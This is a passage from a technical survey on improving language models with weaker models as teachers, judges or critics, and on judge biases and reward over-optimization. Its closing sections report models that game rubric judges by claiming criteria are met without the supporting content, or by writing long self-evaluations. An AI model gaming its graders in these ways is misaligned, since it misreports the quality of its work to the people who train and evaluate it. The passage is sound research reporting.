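Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple model for yes-or-no questions. The correct rule is represented as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Each question is a random point, and the right answer is yes if the point lies on the arrow's side of the origin. The student and the two teachers are also arrows, each at some angle to the correct one. A model is wrong when a point lies on its arrow's side but not on the correct arrow's side, or the reverse, so its error rate is the angle between the two arrows divided by 180 degrees.

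Suppose a student is right 80 percent of the time and its two teachers are right 70 and 60 percent of the time. Their arrows are 36, 54 and 72 degrees from the truth. For each question, the better teacher's answer counts as chosen and the worse teacher's as rejected. If the teachers agree, their answers cancel and the student doesn't change. If only the better teacher answers yes, the student's arrow moves towards the question's point, and if only the worse one does, it moves away. Over many questions, the average movement is in the direction of the better teacher's arrow minus the worse teacher's, with both arrows scaled to length 1.

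Each teacher's arrow has a part along the truth, equal to the cosine of its angle, and a part at right angles to the truth, which holds its mistakes. Subtracting the arrows leaves $\cos 54° - \cos 72° = 0.59 - 0.31 = 0.28$ along the truth. This is positive whenever the first teacher is better than the second, however bad both are. The mistakes are left over as well, and whether training helps depends on how they relate to the student's own. With $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ for the cosines of the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher, the condition for improvement is

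$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\,(e_0 \cdot e_\Delta) > 0$$

where $e_0$ is the part of the student's arrow (also scaled to length 1) that holds its mistakes, and $e_\Delta$ is the same part of the difference between the teachers. The first term is the useful signal, 0.096 in the example. The product $e_0 \cdot e_\Delta$ measures how far the difference between the teachers reinforces mistakes that the student already makes. It is large if the better teacher shares the student's mistakes and the worse one doesn't.

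Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular, so the product is close to zero for most pairs of teachers. Geng and colleagues calculate that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90 percent of teacher pairs with these accuracies can improve the student. This is a mild requirement for language models, which have billions of parameters.

But the guaranteed gain can be tiny. If the three models' mistakes have nothing in common, the same geometry implies that the student can reach at most about 80.2 percent accuracy, and only if training stops early. As training continues, the student's arrow gradually turns to follow the difference between the teachers. A model that pointed exactly along that difference would be right only 57 percent of the time, less often than either teacher. The student can do much better when the teachers make the same mistakes,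 because the subtraction then removes most of them. In the extreme case, where both teachers' arrows lean away from the truth in the same direction, the difference lies only 27 degrees from the truth, and following it would take the student towards 85 percent. This is a reason to take both teachers from one family of models, as Geng and colleagues did.

### What else separates the two answers

The theorem's condition holds easily for teachers whose mistakes are random. Two real models differ in many ways that have nothing to do with quality, such as how often they use bullet points, and when the same two models write every pair, each pair repeats the same difference. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how strongly such a habit gives the preferred answer away. Suppose that the larger model shows some feature in a share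 $p_c$ of its answers and the smaller one in a share $p_r$. Someone who saw only this feature, and guessed at random when it didn't separate the two answers, would pick the chosen one with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the larger model uses bullet points in 70 percent of its answers and the smaller one in 30 percent, guessing which model wrote an answer from its bullet points alone is right 70 percent of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't reduce this. If one model uses more headings than the other for maths and fewer for code, their overall shares can match even though headings still help identify the model within each subject.

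When the answers come from many writers and the judge ranks them only by quality, each writer's answers are sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, so most writing habits no longer predict the label. Habits that correlate with quality still do. For example, length would still predict the label if stronger models generally write longer answers.

Curci and colleagues tested this with preference data that the Allen Institute made for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The original answers came from many models, and a language model judged them. Curci and colleagues kept the prompts, replaced the answers with ones from a single pair of models, and marked the larger model's answer as chosen. Tuning on the original data raised the OLMo 2 model's average on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while tuning on the single-pair data lowered it by 0.14 points, averaged over the pairs they tried. They also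 tuned six finished chat models with up to 8 billion parameters, all of which improved on average with the original data. With answers from Qwen3 models of 4 and 0.6 billion parameters, three got worse and the other three stayed level or gained much less.

During training, the students learned to rank the single-pair data far more accurately than the original data, but their benchmark scores didn't improve to match. Curci and colleagues conclude that the students had learned to recognise which model wrote an answer. Length was one clue, as the 4-billion-parameter model wrote the longer answer in 82 percent of pairs, while the chosen answer was longer in 55 percent of pairs in the original data. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the OLMo 2 pairs wrote answers of almost equal length and their data also gave poor results. For maths answers from one of those pairs, a simple classifier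 that saw only formatting, such as bold text and hash marks, ranked a chosen answer above a rejected one 83 percent of the time, and for another pair of models it did so every time. The researchers didn't retrain the students with the formatting removed, so they haven't shown that it caused the poor results.

As a remedy, they tried dividing nine models into three tiers by benchmark score and drawing the chosen answer from a higher tier than the rejected one. The average gain rose from 0.55 points with single pairs to 1.45 for one student, from 0.82 to 2.00 for another and from 0.15 to 0.54 for a third, while a fourth stayed near zero. All of these gains were well below those from the judged data.

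These results are hard to reconcile with the finding that data from two small Qwen models match the Tülu 3 data, but neither group repeated the other's exact experiment. One difference is that the chosen answers in the Qwen 2.5 data were shorter on average than the rejected ones, at 709 tokens against 777, so the student could not simply learn to write more. Geng and colleagues also tuned the settings carefully for each dataset and reported the best of five runs for their best set-up, whereas Curci and colleagues averaged over several pairs. Until someone runs both designs with the same students, it is safest to conclude only that a well-chosen pair of models can match the Tülu 3 data.

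### Olmo 3 and SmolLM3

The Allen Institute adopted the method for its next family of models, released at the end of 2025, and Geng is one of the contributors. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used it to train Olmo 3 Think, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They started from a model that had already been through SFT on about 2.3 million examples. Further SFT on reasoning from Qwen3 32B made it worse. They then used the Qwen3 32B answers as the chosen ones and paired them with answers from Qwen3 0.6B, the weakest Qwen3 model, to make the difference as large as possible. They removed unsuitable chosen answers but did not filter the rejected ones, because they thought a wrong answer makes a useful contrast.

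DPO on 200,000 prompts raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think's score from 75.8 to 81.9 percent on a set of programming problems and from 66.2 to 70.7 percent on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students. Its score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 37.0 to 34.4 percent. Reinforcement learning in the next stage gave larger gains after DPO than directly after SFT.

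Olmo 3 Think is weaker evidence for learning from worse answers than it may seem, because its chosen answers came from Qwen3 32B, a model as large as the bigger student and better. In the same tests, Qwen3 32B solved 90.2 percent of the programming problems and 70.9 percent of AIME 2025. The experiment does show that answers a student no longer gains from imitating can still help it when they are paired with clearly worse ones. The institute chose this method partly because its usual one needs answers from a varied pool of models, and few openly available models showed their reasoning.

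For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without written reasoning, Ettinger and colleagues used the same two Qwen3 models, added pairs judged by GPT-4.1, and took steps to counter the resulting bias toward long answers. Training on both kinds of pair worked better than training on either alone. After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter version's score on competition maths problems rose from 65.1 to 79.6 percent. A developer with a good judge and a varied pool has a reason to use both methods, since a judged pool supplies the variety that Curci and colleagues found missing from single pairs.

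SmolLM3, a small open model from Hugging Face, came earlier. Ettinger and colleagues say that most recent open reasoning models skipped preference tuning, and they name SmolLM3 as the exception. They also cite it as a precedent for pairing answers from a model that reasons well with answers from one that reasons badly. SmolLM3's developers used SFT and DPO but no reinforcement learning afterwards.

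### Using the weak models' probabilities

A preference pair records only which of two models' answers to a prompt is preferred. The models' token probabilities contain far more detail about how they differ. Zhou and colleagues' weak-to-strong search uses these probabilities to choose among a large model's continuations without changing the large model. Other methods use them for training.

Zhu and colleagues proposed weak-to-strong preference optimization, a modified form of DPO, in 2024. Like weak-to-strong search, it uses the ratio between a small model's probabilities after and before preference tuning, but it trains the large model to change its own probabilities in the same way. For example, a developer can tune a model of 1.5 billion parameters and transfer the change to one of 7 billion, which never has to match the small model's answers.

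Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, apply the same idea token by token in a method they call W2S-OPD. Distillation means training a student to match another model's probabilities, and on-policy means that the student does so on text it has just written itself. Ordinary distillation from a weaker model would drag the student down to that model's level. W2S-OPD therefore builds an artificial teacher out of three models: a frozen copy of the student and two weaker models, one better than the other. At each position in the text, the teacher's probability for a token $t$ is proportional to

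$$p_{\text{student}}(t)\left(\frac{p_{+}(t)}{p_{-}(t)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities from the better and the worse of the two weak models, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose that the student's copy gives the next word "so" a probability of 0.6 and "but" 0.4. The worse weak model gives both 0.5, and the better one gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With $\alpha$ at 1, the products are 0.24 and 0.64, so the teacher's probabilities are 0.27 and 0.73. Where the two weak models agree, the ratio is 1 and the student's own view stands. The formula has the same shape as the one for the best student in preference tuning, with the logarithm of the ratio as the reward and $\alpha$ in the place of $1/\beta$.

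Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way with three contrasts between smaller models. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of competition maths problems and three of programming problems.

| Contrast | Maths, better weak model | Maths, student | Programming, student |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 17.0 | 57.6 |
| 4 billion parameters, after and before reinforcement learning | 48.8 | 51.8 | 60.9 |
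| 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters | 14.9 | 23.0 | 58.8 |
| 4 billion parameters, with a correct and a wrong hint | 14.9 | 18.4 | 58.7 |

In the first contrast, reinforcement learning had made the small model far better at maths than the student. The student still ended up above it, whereas ordinary distillation from the same small model took the student only to 46.5 percent. The second is the closest to delta learning. Both weak models were worse than the student, neither needed new training, and the student gained 6 points in maths. The third needs a correct solution to every problem as the hint, and it helped least in maths.

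With a small correction strength $\alpha$, the teacher hardly differed from the student, and with a large one it was so far from the student's own distribution that results got worse. The student trained on maths with the first contrast also improved from 38.9 to 56.5 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions it had not trained on.

Some of the gain in maths probably came from ability the student already had. Yu and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off. Ettinger and colleagues found that the same model scored 67.8 percent on AIME 2025 with reasoning mode on and 21.7 percent with it off. After training on the first contrast, the student scored 60.1 percent on that test. The tokens this contrast promoted most also fit this explanation, since words that plan a solution made up 15.7 percent of them but 8.6 percent of the text as a whole.

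## Should a weak model judge answers, write them, or criticise them?

A small model can help train a larger student by writing answers for it to imitate, judging the student's answers, or commenting on them so the student can revise them. Writing is the hardest of these jobs because the small model's answers must contain something the student lacks. Judging only requires ranking two answers correctly more often than not. A critic can help by pointing to something worth checking, such as a missing condition, without knowing how to fix it. But the easiest job isn't necessarily the most useful, because a written answer carries far more information than a verdict or a hint.

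### The pull of imitation

SFT on a weak model's answers has an unwelcome ideal result. If $\pi_w$ is the weak model and $\pi$ the student, the average loss over many weak answers to a prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_w}\big[-\log \pi(y)\big] = H(\pi_w) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_w \,\|\, \pi)$$

When a student is trained on a weak model's answers, its expected cross-entropy loss is the entropy of those answers plus the KL divergence between the two models. The student can't change the entropy, and the KL divergence is zero only when the models are identical. With unlimited data and training, the best student is therefore a copy of the weak model, however able the student was at the start.

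*Weak-to-strong Generalization via Formative Learning from Student Demonstrations & Teacher Evaluation* (2025) attributes students' tendency to pick up a weak teacher's mistakes to the pull toward that teacher. Its method, Eve, instead keeps the student close to the student's own reference model. The strong student writes the answers, and the weak teacher only evaluates them.

Suppose the student answers 70 percent of questions correctly and the weak model 50 percent. If the student imitates the weak model perfectly, its accuracy falls to 50 percent. Now suppose the weak model judges the student's answers instead, and prefers a right answer to a wrong one 60 percent of the time. With β at 0.5, the reweighting formula for the best student multiplies the odds of a right answer by $1.5^2$, or 2.25, and the student's accuracy rises to 84 percent. If the judge chooses at random, the multiplier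 is 1 and the student stays at 70 percent. If the judge prefers wrong answers 60 percent of the time, the student falls to 51 percent, about the same as with imitation.

In the researchers' experiments, Eve clearly outperformed earlier weak-to-strong methods and was much more robust to unreliable feedback than plain SFT or refinement, in which the student rewrites the weak model's answers. The example suggests this is because useless verdicts leave the student unchanged, whereas it still copies useless demonstrations.

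In practice, students rarely become exact copies of their teachers, because training stops early and some of the teacher's mistakes are hard to reproduce. EleutherAI, an open research group, trained Llama 3 8B on labels from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and students consistently outperformed their supervisors across 21 language datasets. The form of the loss also matters. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_w \,\|\, \pi)$ becomes very large when the student $\pi$ gives almost no probability to something the weak model $\pi_w$ often writes, so the student has to cover the weak model's mistakes along with its good answers. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) studies the reversed divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_w)$, which lets the student concentrate on the answers the weak model is most confident about.

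A weak model can also be unreliable when it evaluates the student's own answers. Afzali and colleagues ran into this when their judge had to label freshly written text, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the same problem for a weak model that scores every token. Each token's score is the logarithm of its probability under the weak model after reinforcement learning divided by its probability before. If the penalty on the student is too light, the student drifts into text that the weak model finds improbable both before and after its training, and the score becomes noise. A penalty that is too heavy stops the student from following the weak model's improvement at all. The best penalty strength differed between pairs of models, and a higher score did not reliably mean better results on held-out problems.

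Within those limits, transferring the difference between a weak model before and after alignment can improve a finished chat model. In *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (2024), Zhu and colleagues used this method to raise Qwen2-7B-Instruct's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 39.7 to 49.6 percent.

### Reasoning learned from much smaller models

A student trained by imitation can nonetheless perform much better than the model it copies. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had small Qwen 2.5 models write one step-by-step solution to each problem in a set of competition maths problems, then trained larger Qwen 2.5 models on the solutions with SFT. Unlike the students, the small models had already learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning with checkable answers.

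The table gives average accuracy on five tests. Four cover maths and related subjects, and the fifth, GPQA, consists of graduate-level science questions. "Correct only" means the researchers discarded every solution with a wrong final answer. The last column gives the same student's accuracy after its own reinforcement learning.

| Student | Teacher | Teacher alone | Student before | All solutions | Correct only | Reinforcement learning |
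|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, maths | 0.5 billion | 21.2 | 30.7 | 31.8 | 41.6 | 49.3 |
| 7 billion, maths | 1.5 billion | 30.9 | 30.7 | 45.6 | 50.8 | 49.3 |
| 14 billion | 1.5 billion | 30.9 | 35.9 | 42.6 | 47.1 | 54.7 |
| 32 billion | 1.5 billion | 30.9 | 38.9 | 45.4 | 50.9 | 59.6 |
| 32 billion | 14 billion | 54.7 | 38.9 | 58.7 | 59.8 | 59.6 |

Yuan and colleagues report a variant of the performance gap recovered that uses the student's score after reinforcement learning as the ceiling. Their headline figure of 94 percent comes from one pair of models on one set of 500 competition problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter teacher scored 59.0 percent and the 7-billion-parameter student 60.2. The student scored 80.2 after reinforcement learning and 79.0 after SFT on the teacher's correct solutions, so SFT recovered 20.0 of the 21.2 points between the teacher and the ceiling. After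 SFT on all the teacher's solutions, the student scored 71.2 and recovered 58 percent. On GPQA, where the gap was only 2.5 points, the same pair recovered 300 percent.

SFT's gain over the untrained student is easier to interpret as a share of reinforcement learning's gain. For the two larger students and the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, that share was about a third when SFT used all solutions and nearly three fifths when it used only correct ones. These rows are the best evidence that a student can benefit from imitating a model worse than itself. In the last row, the teacher was weak only in size, since it scored 16 points above the student before training.

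Whether the teacher reasoned at length mattered more than its size or accuracy. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model without reinforcement learning scored 42.5 percent on a 40-question maths contest, while the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoner scored 27.5 percent. Yet the 7-billion-parameter student reached 71.2 percent on the competition problems after imitating the small reasoner and 67.2 percent after imitating the large model. Enlarging a teacher that did not reason at length, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, did not meaningfully improve the student.

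When Yuan and colleagues kept only the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher's solutions with wrong final answers, the 7-billion-parameter student's average still rose from 30.7 to 43.8. In one example, the teacher set the problem out properly but made a numerical error. The untrained student answered incorrectly in 307 tokens. After training, it wrote 984 tokens, kept the teacher's structure and corrected the arithmetic.

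The students seem to have learned a habit more than any mathematics. Some of the gain may come simply from learning the expected answer format. The untrained 7-billion-parameter student scored 14.1 percent on GPQA, where guessing among four options would give 25 percent, probably because it often failed to answer in that format. This also helps explain why SFT on weak answers usually made students worse in the delta learning experiments, since those students had already been through instruction training and had little left to learn from the form of an answer.

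However, a teacher can be too weak for a student to benefit from imitating all its solutions. The 0.5-billion-parameter teacher solved only 32.2 percent of the competition problems, and imitating all its solutions lowered the 7-billion-parameter student's score on them from 60.2 to 52.0. Imitating only the correct solutions raised the student's score to 69.2.

### Letting the student rewrite the weak answer

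A student that copies a weak solution makes no use of what it already knows while the training data is being written. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Alice*, have the student improve each answer before learning from it. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. They fine-tune the weak teacher on correct answers to half of the training questions.
2. The teacher answers each remaining question 100 times. The researchers group the answers by similarity and take one from the largest group as the teacher's answer.
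3. Another model reads one answer from each group and writes a few sentences, in the teacher's voice, about what the teacher is unsure of.
4. The student answers the question by itself. It then sees its own answer, the teacher's answer and the statement of uncertainty, and writes a final version.
5. The researchers fine-tune the student on the final versions.

In one problem, a man who can squat 135 pounds adds 265 through training and then puts on a magical bracer that increases his strength by 600 percent. The teacher added 135 and 265 to get 300, tripled it and answered 900. It expressed uncertainty about how to apply the 600 percent but not about the faulty addition. The student corrected both steps and answered 2,800.

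Wu, Qian and colleagues tested Alice with four combinations of models on four question sets. It beat imitation of the teacher's step-by-step answers in 15 of the 16 comparisons and fine-tuning on correct answers in all 16. The largest gains were on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 57.7 percent there after imitating a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, 61.3 percent after training on correct solutions and 72.3 percent with Alice. Leaving out the statement of uncertainty lowered a 7-billion-parameter student's score by 6.5 points on GSM8K and by 1 to 3 points on the other sets.

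The comparison makes the method look better than it is. The students were already chat models, and the results table omits their scores before training. In Geng and colleagues' tests, Qwen 2.5 3B scored 77.7 percent on GSM8K as released, more than a model of the same size and family scored after training with Alice. The two groups tested the models differently, but fine-tuning on short solutions seems to have made these students worse, and Alice seems mainly to have done less damage. The supervision also wasn't entirely weak, because the model that wrote the uncertainty statements had about 70 billion parameters, ten times as many as the largest Qwen student.

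Rewriting, or refinement, has some theoretical support. *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that plain fine-tuning on weak labels has fundamental limits, which refinement can overcome by drawing on knowledge the strong model already has. Under similar assumptions, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, by Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, shows that refinement also leaves an error that more data from the same teacher would not remove.

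### Weak critics

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, use the weak model only as a critic. The strong model answers a question, the weak model comments on the answer, and the strong model revises it. They first tried this without any training. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, received comments from a 3.8-billion-parameter model in the same family, and Qwen3-8B received comments from Qwen3-1.7B.

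| Test | Strong model alone | With weak criticism | With the worst criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 50.5 | 52.0 | 51.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 61.6 | 72.1 | 68.3 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (maths) | 71.7 | 75.0 | not tested |

For the last column, the researchers took a comment that had led the strong model to replace a right answer with a wrong one, if such a comment existed, and attached it to a new answer. On IFEval, even these comments produced almost two thirds of the improvement. Much of the gain may therefore come from the chance to revise, but Jin and colleagues did not test having the strong model revise without a comment. The gains on the other tests were about three of 198 questions on GPQA and two of 60 problems on AIME.

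With several attempts per question, both the benefit of the weak critic and the harm from bad comments looked larger. When Phi-4 made four attempts at each GPQA question, at least one was right on 74.8 percent of questions without criticism, 77.3 percent with the weak critic and 68.2 percent with the worst criticism. A model can score higher on this measure by varying its answers as well as by being more skilled, because spreading guesses over the four options makes it more likely that one of them is right.

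Jin and colleagues then trained the improvement into the strong model, in a procedure they call on-policy critique distillation. In each round the strong model writes eight answers to every question, and the weak model comments on each. The strong model revises, and the researchers keep a comment only if the revised answer is correct and a separate check finds the comment relevant. The strong model with the comment in its prompt then acts as the teacher, and the same model without the comment is the student. For a question $x$, a comment $f$ and an answer $y$, training minimises

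$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, \pi_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\Big)$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to position $t$ and the second distribution stays fixed during the update. Suppose that a comment asks the model to check for negative solutions. With the comment in view, the model gives more probability to words that begin such a check, and the student learns to do the same without being reminded. The weak model's own wording never becomes something to imitate.

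On IFEval, Phi-4's average accuracy rose from 61.6 to 68.7 percent. It reached 68.1 in the first eight training steps, fell to 64.8 and then recovered. The science result is less reliable. Qwen3-4B trained on 129 GPQA questions with a 1.7-billion-parameter critic. Its accuracy on 121 other questions rose from 38.2 to 42.7 percent after six rounds, then fell to 39.3 by the tenth. A developer would need held-out questions with known answers to know when to stop training. Jin and colleagues compare the trained models only with the same models before training, so their results don't show that a weak model is more useful as a critic than as a judge or a writer.

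### When each use has won

Whether a student model should imitate a teacher or learn from a critic's preferences depends partly on how good the student's own attempts are. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) uses a toy problem with 100 possible actions, each with its own reward. One student imitated 500,000 actions sampled from a much better teacher. Another learned from a critic's preferences between actions the student itself had sampled. The second student improved but remained far behind the first because few of the actions it sampled were good. The researchers expect learning from preferences to work better if the student's samples include actions above the 80th percentile.

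A strong student's own attempts are usually better than anything a weak teacher could show it, which favours using the teacher as a judge, as in Eve. Yuan and colleagues' students were an exception. They almost never reasoned at length unprompted, so a judge would have had few such answers to reward, and even poor examples of long reasoning were more useful to them than good judgements.

The choice also depends on whether the developer can check answers. Both the best imitation results and the distillation of criticism relied on filtering out whatever led to a wrong answer, which requires an answer key or an automatic check. A developer who has either could train the student directly by reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues' argument for imitation is then mainly that it is faster, since SFT on correct solutions took a twenty-fifth of the training time for the 7-billion-parameter student.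 For advice, essays and other answers that no program can mark, a developer would have to use the weak model's solutions or comments unfiltered.

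## What errors does a weak judge pass on?

When no program can check the answers, the student learns what a good answer is from the judge's verdicts alone, including the judge's regular mistakes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score for an answer $y$ as the sum of three parts:

$$J(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + B(y) + \varepsilon$$

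Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $B$ is the combined effect of the judge's biases, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. More labels average out the noise but leave $B$ unchanged. Typical biases favor long answers, flattery and claims that the answer is correct.

### Tasks the judge cannot do

Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo rank nine answers to each of 18,500 prompts in Chinese and English. People then checked a sample of 500 pairs from each main category. The table gives the share of the judge's verdicts they found correct, excluding ties.

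| Kind of task | Judge alone | Staged procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 78.05% | 78.05% |
| Mathematics | 55.55% | 80.0% |
| Multiple choice | 48.13% | 82.21% |
| Other (reasoning, reading comprehension, summaries) | 56.60% | 56.60% |
| All | 58.60% | 68.35% |

With 500 pairs, the margin of error is about 4 points either way, so the judge's verdicts were no better than coin flips on multiple-choice questions and only slightly better on mathematics. The judge had instructions to reason before scoring, and it compared every pair in both orders. GPT-3.5 Turbo also wasn't a weak judge for this 13-billion-parameter student. A much smaller model without special training would probably do no better.

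The staged procedure applies only to mathematics and multiple choice:

1. The judge extracts the final answer from each response and compares it with the known correct answer.
2. Every correct response ranks above every wrong one. Two wrong responses count as a tie, and the pair has no effect on training.
3. The judge compares the correct responses with each other, checking each step of the reasoning.

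Most of the gain probably comes from the answer key, since the judge no longer has to solve the problem. The procedure therefore doesn't help with open questions or summaries.

### Style over correctness

When GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't tell which answer was right, it tended to score the more detailed and polished one higher. Li and colleagues trained a reward model on its judgments, then used it to train the student by reinforcement learning. Evaluators compared the models' answers to 240 test prompts without knowing which model wrote which. They also judged whether each answer was satisfactory by itself, meaning honest, harmless and helpful.

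| Student | Satisfactory answers | Preferred to the student before training |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 62.92% | – |
| Judge's own labels, early in training | 62.50% | 51.45% |
| Judge's own labels, middle | 58.33% | 58.13% |
| Judge's own labels, late | 54.58% | 54.37% |
| Staged labels, middle | 65.00% | 56.87% |

Midway through the student's training on the judge's own labels, people preferred its answers more often but found fewer of them satisfactory. When prompted for the next line of a classical Chinese poem, the student gave only the line before training. Afterwards it added a long, inaccurate commentary on the poem. In another case, both versions gave the right price for a haircut with a tip, and the trained version was preferred because it showed the calculation.

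The drop from 62.92 to 58.33 percent is only 11 prompts out of 240, which could partly be chance. But the average score on four standard benchmarks also fell, from 47.3 to 39.4, after 360 training steps on the judge's own labels, while it stayed at 47.3 with the staged labels. The more accurate mathematics labels mainly prevented damage and did not make the student better at mathematics. Its GSM8K score improved a little with the judge's own labels and not at all with the staged ones.

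### Long answers

In the preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues found that the chosen answer was at least 538 tokens, or several paragraphs, longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the pairs judged by a GPT model. The figure was 564 tokens for pairs made without a judge, by always choosing a larger Qwen3 model's answer over a smaller one's. A capable judge that had read both answers therefore produced nearly the same skew toward length as this rule. Models tuned on such data write much longer answers, which Ettinger and colleagues found useful for reasoning problems but a nuisance in ordinary conversation.

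The skew varies between datasets. Curci and colleagues found a median length difference of 64 characters in the judged data for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, compared with 510 when they replaced the answers with ones from two Qwen3 models.

Some judges seem to reward length almost regardless of content. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier medical experiment in which long answers kept their high scores even when the researchers paired them with unrelated questions.

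### Text like the judge's own

Ansari and colleagues tested whether judges favour their own writing. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with the writers' names hidden. A model's own answer might be the best, so the researchers compared the rank it gave that answer with the average rank from the other seven judges. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. Naming the writers reduced the bias by only 0.09 places. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

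Judges also favor models that resemble them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark other models' written answers to difficult questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted 71 percent of the answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 67 percent of those from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, even though the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51 percent against 41 percent). Every judge gave models whose mistakes resembled its own higher scores than their accuracy deserved. The effect was stronger for judges with fewer than 32 billion parameters.

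In training, a judge's bias towards writing like its own pulls the student towards the judge's style whenever one answer in a pair resembles it more. The bias can also hide this problem during evaluation. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that judges favour students trained on text from a related model, and that the effect is stronger when the models are more closely related or more of the training text is synthetic. A developer who evaluates the student with a model related to the one that supplied its training data will probably get an inflated score.

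### Over-optimization

The reward model's scores for Li and colleagues' student kept rising while the student's benchmark results fell. This is over-optimization, in which training raises an imperfect score so far that real quality stops improving and then drops.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave the effect its first precise measurement. Human evaluation at the necessary scale would have been too expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people and supply the gold reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter student against each small reward model, either by reinforcement learning or by sampling $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest score (best-of-$n$). With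 $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the small reward model (this $\beta$ is not the penalty strength in DPO). $\alpha$ describes how fast quality rises at the start, and $\beta$ describes how strongly it bends down later. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25, best-of-$n$ reaches its highest gold reward, 1.0, at $d = 2$, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 150 answers. Keeping the best of 22,000 raises $d$ to 3 and lowers the gold reward to 0.75, although the chosen answer has a higher score than before. Gao and colleagues found the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger reward models gave better gold rewards,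 but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance.

For quality to fall, the relation between score and quality has to change as the student moves away from its starting point. For instance, a preference for detail may be a fair guide to quality among the answers that the reference model usually writes, but a bad one among answers that training has already padded. Random error in the score doesn't explain the fall. If the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average 1 point better. Choosing answers with higher scores would then improve quality by less than the scores suggest, but it wouldn't lower quality on average.

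Overoptimization also occurs in methods that leave out the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for it in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality. Ettinger and colleagues saw a similar pattern as they added preference data. Results on open-ended requests and logic puzzles improved up to about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then levelled off or got worse, while results on competition mathematics were still improving at that point.

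Newer work finds the same curve when a language model scores answers against a rubric, a list of criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a student on medical questions and evaluated it on a harder medical test. The student's gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the score it was trained to increase rose to 72 percent. In science, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

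*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that, as training went on, answers increasingly claimed to satisfy the rubric even when the derivation or explanation it asked for was missing. Answers that averaged 0.83 on the original rubric averaged 0.42 when regraded with a stricter judge prompt that required supporting text for each criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites similar reports of models getting past the judge by writing long evaluations of their own work.

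How much more data would postpone the decline? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on the improvement $\Delta$ that $M$ comparisons can support:

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

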